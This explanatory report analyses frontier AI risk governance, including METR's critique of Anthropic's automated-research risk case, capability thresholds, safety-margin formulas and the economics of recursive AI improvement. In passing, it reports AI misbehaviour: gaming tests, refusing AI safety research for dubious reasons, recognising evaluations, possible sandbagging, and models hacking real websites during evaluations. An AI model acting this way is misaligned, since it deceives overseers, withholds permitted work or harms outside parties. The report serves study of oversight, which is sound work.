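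METR examined Anthropic's evidence in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further gains. A saturated test can't support an argument that the model is incapable, because the model has passed it. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

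The most important question in the staff survey was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR pointed out that someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

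Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them in this case, but noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted that person as agreeing that the model was below the threshold. METR treated the miscount as a significant problem in its original review, then removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

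The survey's wording may have influenced answers in the same direction. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the table with the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such questions well, because its earlier experiments had shown that developers are poor at estimating how AI affects their work.

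A different objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had asked whether the model could take over research completely, but METR argued that progress could speed up dramatically before that. Research might move much faster if models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. An inability argument can therefore fail because the developer tested for the wrong ability.

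METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research.

METR (2026) had reached a similar position in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage. It agreed with that conclusion, and was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

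Evidence from public use arrives after the decision to deploy a model. Public use of Opus 4.6 could reassure METR about that model, but it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release it. It helps with Mythos Preview only through the continuity argument, which had just become weaker. A developer can get some of the evidence earlier by giving a model to a few users first, but a small group will encounter fewer rare failures than the public would.

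METR was also not fully independent of Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication of the review of automated research. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR wants no such veto in future. The review was still very critical, which suggests that the arrangement did not soften it much.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has now published a series of ratings for the risk that its models' own misaligned actions lead to severe harm.

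| Date | Main model or models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) first described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. On 25 June, it changed the summary to match the main text.

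The August report came out on the 14th and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In the reasoning Mowshowitz quotes, the company's arguments would still support "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. It did not claim to have found its models more dangerous than it had thought.

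Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate of expected harm because the worst possibilities dominate the average, as they did in the break-even calculation. Mowshowitz, who doubts several steps in Anthropic's argument, agreed that the uncertainty would justify "low" even if he accepted them all.

The series is only rough evidence of a trend. The rating "very low" covered three models between October and April, although Anthropic believed the last was riskier than the others. The outcome being assessed also changed in April, from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful". Readers can conclude that Anthropic has become less confident in its models' safety over ten months, but they can't tell how much the risk itself has risen.

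Anthropic was also less sure of its judgement of automated research in August than in previous reports, though it rated the risk "low", according to a news report carried by Webull. Axios quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability. METR had described the same weakness in the spring, when the model in question was Opus 4.6.

### The case for gradual progress

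Someone who rejects premise 3 can accept that the continuity argument fails when there is a large jump, but reply that large jumps are rare. If developers move in small steps, each model is a fair guide to the next. A slightly dangerous model should appear before a very dangerous one, and its failures should be small enough to survive and learn from.

An appendix to the report on Opus 4.6 gives this view some support. Anthropic found that its earlier models' behaviour had not changed in major ways between testing, internal use and public use. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, sometimes wrote code that passed a set of tests without solving the underlying problem. Users saw this after release, but it had already shown up in testing. The nearest thing to an exception that Anthropic knew of was Opus 4.5, which sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic had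 missed this, but the UK AI Security Institute found it before the public release.

Opus 4.5 had also been bad at subtle deception when researchers tried to elicit it. If Opus 4.6 was only a moderate step up, it was unlikely to deceive well enough to get past all of Anthropic's tests. So when the step between models is small, the old model's record applies to the new one, and the tests that revealed the old model's faults are still likely to work.

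Anthropic gave a rough limit on how much a new model can change before it would no longer expect its argument to apply. The limit is reached when the new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last deployed model the report covered, or pretraining gains equivalent to at least five times as much computation. A developer can check this before testing the model, which makes it more useful than a vague promise to watch for big changes. On its own, though, the rule would allow three fourfold increases in a row, which together make a 64-fold increase. Similarity fades over a series of steps even if each one is small. If a record has a 95% chance of carrying over from each model to the next, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of carrying over ten times in a row.

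A new system can also be slightly more capable overall but much better at the skill that matters. Mowshowitz compares Model 2 with Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capability, which he equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic did not give it a full range of general skills. Even if he is right, the example is a reason not to judge how similar two systems are by a single overall score.

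Even if problems appear while they are small, somebody still has to notice them. METR found some minor misaligned behaviours in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and thought there might be others. It also worried that the model could recognise when it was being tested, which would make its behaviour in tests a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

The 2026 incidents are mixed evidence on this point. They support the gradual view because the damage was minor and the developers changed their practices afterwards. But a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that by the company's own account the earliest incident in its tests happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

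Mowshowitz makes the same complaint. He writes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three of those cases, or about one in 47,000. A developer finds failures this rare only by searching for them. Mowshowitz asks whether a company that missed these would notice something worse.

A developer can use a failure as a warning about its next model only if it discovers the failure before releasing that model. The first incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't start looking through its records until late July, after it had released Mythos 5 in June.

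## How thresholds allow for growth in capability

Premise 4 is that capability grows quickly relative to safeguards. Whether this is true depends on how fast models approach a dangerous ability and how long a developer needs to notice and prepare. A three-month delay in noticing a failure matters much more if models become twice as capable in that time than if they stay the same. Developers set thresholds so that they start preparing early enough.

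### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold can limit the computation a developer uses to train a model, the abilities the model has, or the risk it creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these three types and assigns each a different use.

The computation used to train a model is easy to measure, and a developer can predict it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses a limit of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on their developers. But computation is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. A fixed limit also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same result to a third every year, a developer could match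 a model at the EU's limit two years later with a ninth of the computation, and the new model would fall below the limit.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which is closer to the harm and still possible to test. But the same ability can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society defends itself. A developer who considers whether harm is possible but not how likely it is may set the threshold too low.

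A risk threshold sets a maximum probability for a harm of a given size. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly as well. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those when making decisions.

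Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a successful biological attack. If the company estimates a 1 in 100 chance of a serious attempt per year, it can tolerate a success rate of 1%, and its capability threshold is the level of ability that would raise the success rate to 1%. If the chance of an attempt is really 1 in 10, the tolerable success rate falls to 0.1%. The capability threshold is therefore only as reliable as the company's guess about how likely an attempt is, even though it looks firmer than the risk estimate.

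A company could also build its margin into the risk thresholds. *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comparison of company policies with government guidance, tentatively suggests setting the threshold for one safety level at a hundredth of the risk for the level above. Even a hundredfold gap may not give the company much time, because risk can rise much faster than skill. In the 20-step attack described earlier, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% multiplied the chance of success by about thirty.

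### If-then commitments

In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described its capability thresholds and the safeguards they require as an if-then structure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out a stricter version, in which the developer measures both the risk and the safeguards. The risk indicator might be a score on a test of hacking skill, and the safeguard indicator might be the share of harmful requests that a filter stops. When the risk indicator reaches a stated value, the safeguard indicator must reach its own stated value, and the developer has to explain why the remaining risk would then be acceptable. If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses.

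A threshold commitment is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on when models will become dangerous. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year and someone who expects one in 2050 can both sign it. Its weakness is that safeguards take time to build. If a developer starts building them only when a model becomes dangerous, the model will lack safeguards until they are finished.

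### Deriving the safety margin

Let *T* be the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous without new safeguards, measured on a scale where capability grows by doubling. Let *d* be the doubling time in months, *e* the number of months between tests, and *s* the number of months it takes to build the safeguards.

Suppose today's test puts the model's capability at *C*. The developer can start on the safeguards now or wait for the next test. If it waits, the safeguards will be ready in *e* + *s* months at the earliest, and by then capability will have grown to

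*C* × 2^((*e* + *s*)/*d*).

Waiting is safe only if that figure is below *T*. The developer must therefore start work as soon as a test shows a capability of

*T* × 2^(−(*e* + *s*)/*d*).

If a developer tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards, it has to plan nine months ahead. The table gives the level at which work must start, as a share of *T*, for three doubling times. It also shows the effect of testing half as often, and of stopping all growth in capability while the developer builds the safeguards.

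| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months, 6 months to build | Tests every 6 months, 6 months to build | Tests every 3 months, growth paused during building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 41% | 30% | 74% |
| 4 months | 21% | 12.5% | 59% |
| 89 days | 12% | 6% | 49% |

If capability doubles every four months, the developer must act when the model has about a fifth of the dangerous capability. Many people would correctly call the present system plainly safe at that point.

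If a developer underestimates how fast capability grows, its safeguards can be ready too late. For example, a developer might assume that capability doubles every seven months and set its alarm at 41% of *T*, when capability really doubles every four months. If the model reaches 41% just after a test, the developer finds out three months later and finishes the safeguards six months after that. Capability will pass *T* about five months after reaching 41%, and will be almost twice *T* by the time the safeguards are ready.

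The pause column is the most hopeful part of the table because a developer that can stop capability growth while it builds safeguards needs a margin only for the time between tests. A halt counts as a pause only if it covers models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

### How fast capability is growing

The three doubling times are for a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR usually reports the horizon for a success rate of 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

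METR estimated that the time horizons of AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so starting in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the estimate. The 89-day estimate predates March 2026, when METR corrected a modelling problem and cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

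Later estimates cluster around four months. The UK AI Security Institute found 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's horizon at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave 4 to 4.5 months in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). These estimates are not fully independent, since much of the evidence comes from METR's tests. Four months is still the most reasonable of the three rates for planning, because the seven-month rate gives a lot of weight to years of slower growth and the 89-day rate rests on a short period.

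The tests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model becomes dangerous when it can do work that takes a skilled person a 160-hour month, safeguard work must start when its horizon reaches 34 hours at a four-month doubling time, or 19 hours at an 89-day doubling time. Both are above the range METR can measure reliably. If the danger begins at a 40-hour week, then at a four-month doubling time safeguard work must start at about 8 hours, which METR can still measure.

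Time horizon is an imperfect proxy for danger. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a long horizon on them is weak evidence that a model can help a beginner handle a virus. An attacker with many attempts may need much less than a 50% success rate, while a secret plan that would fail if detected may need much more. A doubled horizon also doesn't mean that the danger has doubled. The formula requires a scale on which 21% of *T* makes sense, and no such scale exists for a threshold like meaningful help to a novice.

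However, it can be restated without a scale. The developer should start when it thinks the model could reach the threshold within *e* + *s* months. The developer then has to forecast dates instead of measuring capability. A forecast is harder to check, but it can be made for every kind of threshold.

### How long safeguards take

There is much less evidence about *s*. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) described the protections it would need for the next safety level, ASL-3. It expected them to require substantial effort and thought they might become relevant within a year or two. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company applied ASL-3 standards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the plan.

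Twenty months probably overstates how long the protections took to build, because Anthropic may not have had an earlier model that needed them. If similar protections did take 20 months, though, a developer who tested every three months would have to start building them at 10% of *T* if the doubling time were seven months, and at 2% if it were four.

The next set of protections looks harder. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to resist attackers with the resources of a state. The company's own plan at that threshold includes "moonshot" research projects on security. A developer can't give a reliable *s* for a safeguard that still needs research. This supports premise 4 at least as much as the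 growth figures do, since even slow growth is too fast if nobody knows how to build the safeguard.

### Testing intervals and buffers in company policies

According to METR, nine of the twelve published frameworks state how often the developer will test its models. The early rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave a margin for growth in capability in several ways.

Anthropic (2023) explicitly gave successor models as its reason for regular tests. It judged that Claude 2 posed no significant risk of catastrophe, but saw a real risk that the next generation would qualify for ASL-3. Its policy required a sixfold buffer and tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods, or every three months to catch other improvements.

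If the buffer uses the same unit, a model that just stays below the alarm in one test can grow fourfold before the next, which takes it to two thirds of the threshold. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for surprises and very little time to build safeguards. But Anthropic had also committed to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. The buffer covered the time between tests, and the pause covered the time needed to build safeguards, as in the last column of the table.

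In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. The company explains in the current policy's change log that testing every three months had pushed teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

The case for fewer, better tests is reasonable, but with a four-month doubling time, three more months between tests means that work must start at a level about 1.7 times lower. The longer interval is worthwhile only if the better tests reduce the likely underestimate of a model's abilities by more than that. The argument about the buffer is less convincing, because uncertainty about the right size of a margin is normally a reason to make it larger. Anthropic kept the idea of a margin, since it still had to argue that its models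 were sufficiently far from each threshold and informally estimate how further progress would affect them, but outsiders no longer had a number to check.

Anthropic later weakened its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, replaced this with goals for the company, recommendations for the industry and commitments to delay that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. By the figures in the table, however, a developer that can't count on a pause has to start preparing at 21% of *T* instead of 59%, so the weaker commitment makes much earlier preparation necessary.

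Anthropic's current policy can shorten the wait for a new risk analysis after a large jump in capability, provided the company recognises the jump. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, but it must analyse a significantly more capable model separately when it releases that model to the public. If it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to analyse that model.

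In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which flags a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This corresponds to *e* in the formula. In early 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues report that Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within the next few months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. The alert worked as designed, but whether it came early enough depends on how long the safeguards took.

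### Forecasts of the next tier

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accounts for growth in capability by requiring signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They must also define a risk tier that their model has not yet reached.

A developer can use a forecast to decide when to start work on safeguards, but the date depends on how much risk of being late it accepts. Suppose a company sees a 50% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and a 10% chance of reaching it within five months, and its safeguards take six months to prepare. If it plans for the median, it can wait six months before starting. If it wants a 90% chance of having the safeguards ready in time, it should have started a month ago.

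The companies make these forecasts themselves and may prefer late dates, which put off expensive work. Still, a regulator can check a dated forecast against what happened much more easily than an informal judgement that a threshold is far away. A company whose models keep reaching tiers earlier than it forecast will have trouble defending its next estimate.

### A proposal for common thresholds

Margins are hard to compare across companies because their thresholds differ. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI defines its level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much expected harm the model adds, so the same model could reach one and not the other. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained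 no cyber threshold.

The July 2026 proposal would translate the thresholds for misuse into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm from a success. It then subtracts the harm expected without AI. A final factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public access through an API, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for published weights.

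Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success causes $5 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the total rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million of damage a year. Restricting access to trusted users might reduce the added damage to $40 million, if the release factor were 0.2.

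Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each phase of a multi-phase attack, as in the 20-step example. To use the calculation as an early warning, a developer would have to enter the success rates it expects nine months from now rather than the ones it measures today.

The numbers remain very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate global damage from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their parameter values as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. The proposal therefore gives companies and auditors a common way to argue about a threshold, but does not yet establish where it should be.

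One proposal for automated AI research is to measure the rate of AI progress, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Anthropic has a threshold of this kind. One way to cross it is for the rate of progress to double for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, a doubled rate means they improve about 81-fold in a year.

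This threshold matters so much for all the others because the safety-margin formula depends on the rate of progress. If that rate doubles, the doubling time halves, and the share of *T* at which work must start is squared. When the doubling time falls from four months to two, the share falls from 21% to about 4%, and every alarm set for the old rate comes far too late. A change in trend also takes time to confirm, and the faster growth uses up some of the margin in the meantime. Anthropic allows for this in part by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

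### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's cyber designations show how fast a developer's models can move between two of its thresholds. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

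OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The system card described the High designation as a precaution. On 7 August, the company said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* named Astra OpenAI's first Critical model on 1 September, about seven months after the first High designation. OpenAI began a limited release of Astra on 3 September.

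Seven months is less than the nine in the example, so a developer with the same testing and building times could have been two months late if it began work on Critical safeguards only on reaching High. The deadline was actually even earlier, because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development.

The interval is weaker evidence about the growth of capability itself. Both dates record a company's judgement of whether a model met a written definition. The High designation may have been a precaution, made before a model clearly met the definition, in which case the true gap was even shorter. OpenAI may also have been cautious in calling Astra Critical, which would make the true gap longer. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of the Critical level at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so those companies' designations can't be used as a check.

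### Vague thresholds and late revisions

Newman and colleagues regard thresholds as one of the few things that might make a company refuse to release a model. They object that companies choose the thresholds, use ambiguous methods and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds, with adequate margins for uncertainty. They also cite a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. A test of one agent could therefore miss much of what customers will be able to do with many.

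Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its commitments require. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each point would score 51%, which suggests that the field's novelty explains only some of the vagueness.

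The developers reply that such precision would be false. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that fixed lists of future safeguards proved too rigid. It acknowledges that, as a result, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It also agrees with much of what Newman and colleagues want, since it thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

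The history of Anthropic's own research threshold supports both sides. The company revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, leaving overall progress constant. That fits a threshold meant to detect runaway growth. It also means that a model could do a very large share of the research without triggering the safeguards for this case, although the policy has a separate test for a model that can replace all of the company's researchers.

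A more serious charge is that companies revise thresholds or safeguards when a model is about to reach them. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level in advance. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic explains the May change by saying that the threat it had in mind would require many people to have unguarded access to the model. They would be more likely to get that access, it says, by tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions than through an employee who stole it.

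That explanation may well be correct, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company understood the threat better or was unable to meet its own standard. Some revision is unavoidable because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes, rapid change in the field has left little stable scientific consensus. Applying changes to the safeguards only from the model after next would remove most of the suspicion, though it would occasionally keep a pointless requirement in place for a few months.

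### What a passed test can show

Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a deeper objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous. They argue that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that does nothing dangerous in a test may still be able to, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back. Yet the frameworks treat a model that stays below a threshold as though it lacked the ability.

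They apply the same reasoning to testing intervals. OpenAI's rule of testing at each doubling of effective compute depends on a 1.5-fold increase never unlocking a dangerous ability, which nobody knows to be true. OpenAI also allowed itself to investigate and overrule a worrying result, but had no comparable way to detect a reassuring result that was wrong.

The safety-margin formula has the same weakness, because it assumes that the next test will detect the ability. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of missing it. To give itself two chances before building must begin, the developer has to add another interval to the margin and set the alarm at

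*T* × 2^(−(2*e* + *s*)/*d*).

With a four-month doubling time, this lowers the starting point from 21% of *T* to 12.5%. If the two tests miss independently, the chance that both miss is 4%.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish figures such as the total risk they expect to create, the chance that a test misses something, and the amount of risk they will accept. They would rather have an honest guess than no number. Koessler and colleagues also see value in numerical limits, but warn that strict ones could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because a published guess can be useful to critics even if it is too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

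Developers have answered part of the objection. When Collman and colleagues wrote, they knew of no analysis in which Anthropic weighed the risk it was creating against the benefits of its work. Anthropic must now explain in every risk report whether the benefits justify the risks, and say when the risk is significant in absolute terms. Its policy does not require a probability, so a reader still can't do the break-even calculation.

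No published number would deal with a model that deliberately does badly in tests. Collman and colleagues think highly capable models will probably be able to do this, and that testers may have only a short time in which they can detect a given ability. A second test adds little protection against such a model, since a model that recognises one test as a test will probably recognise the next.

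## How releasing one system affects the next

Releasing a model may make the next one arrive sooner, so a developer that has worked out a safety margin can still lose part of it. Premise 5 is that a release affects when the successor arrives and how well guarded it is. Some of these effects raise the successor's risk and others lower it, and a single release can have all of them.

### Revenue and larger training runs

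Customers pay to use a model, and its developer can spend the money on chips to train the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a feedback loop in which a more capable model earns more, the income buys computation and data, and these produce an even more capable model. The loop can run inside one company even if AI has little effect on the wider economy.

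According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, the revenue of AI laboratories has about tripled each year, with Anthropic among the exceptions. But most of the money that laboratories spend comes from investors, who are paying for what they expect later. A release therefore brings in revenue and also gives investors evidence about what to expect.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $40 billion a year on computation, half from sales and half from investors. A successful release raises sales by a quarter, investors increase their funding by the same proportion, and the budget grows to $50 billion. The computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, an increase of a quarter takes a little under two months, so the release would bring a training run of a given size forward by about that much.

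The company might not be able to spend the money that fast. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues still expect that, if computation remains important, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow the growth of revenue and training runs. Their inference is reasonable, and the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but nobody has measured its size. They list the effect of better models on a laboratory's financing costs among the things they would most like to know.

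### Pressure on rivals

A release may also push competitors to respond. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks the industry, reported that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers. The gap between first and fourth was 22 points, which means that voters would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth-place model's about 53% of the time. With a gap this small, one good release can change the order, so every company has a reason to respond quickly.

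Rivals can respond to a release without building a larger model. Stanford HAI thinks that when models' scores are close, competition shifts towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. Rivals may also have been about to release something anyway, in which case the first release changed little. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so the best evidence that it sped up rivals is still testimony, such as Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field. His admission is somewhat credible because it is awkward for his company.

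Releasing a system might also lower the risk from the next generation if it keeps a careful developer ahead. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says a slowdown by everyone would probably be good, but it shares the worry behind the deployment problem, that less cautious developers could catch up. A pause by one company would mainly change who is in front. Anthropic benefits from this argument, though it could still be correct. That depends on the leader being more careful than its rivals, and on the rivals not speeding up so much that they cancel out the benefit of its care.

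### Present models in AI research

Developers also use their present models to build the next ones. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this, and all the figures in the table are self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Measures volume, not value |
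| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Almost certainly overstates productivity, as Anthropic admits |
| Staff estimates of their own output | No AI | About 4 times as much, March 2026 | People often overestimate the help they get |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Depends on how slow the starting code was |
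| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic rated its own work |

In the last row, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Claude either leads or collaborates (does large pieces under close direction) on more than 90% of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The company compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

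None of these percentages measures how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would take 74% as long, which makes it only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead made 90% of the work four times as fast, research would go about three times as fast, and the remaining tenth of the work would take up nearly a third of the time. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since human review of code has become a bottleneck.

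Choosing what to work on may be another bottleneck. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude judge preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but the first set of moments made them look much better than they would in typical research.

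The 52-fold speed-up should also be compared with a test described by The Decoder, in which METR gave six models a small training program that people had already made about 33 times faster through dozens of improvements. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but their contributions were small. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) liken such agents to apple-picking robots that so far take mostly the low-hanging fruit. A model can therefore be superhuman at improving neglected code but of little use on code that experts have spent years improving, and a frontier laboratory has plenty of both kinds.

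Outsiders can't check much of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that almost all the useful evidence comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training computation. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In a simplified notation, it occurs if

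*r* × *u* × *c* > 1.

The first term, *r*, is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency grows when developers need less computation to train a model of the same ability. The second, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The third, *c*, is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

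They set *r* at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, and they estimate *c* at 6.5 from past models. So *u* has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, and the product of the three terms is about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining at present, though it seems to be getting stronger.

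Other plausible inputs easily overturn that conclusion. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, *r* rises to about 2.1, and *u* needs to be only about 7%, below the 9% observed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is more than tripling, *r* falls and the threshold for *u* rises.

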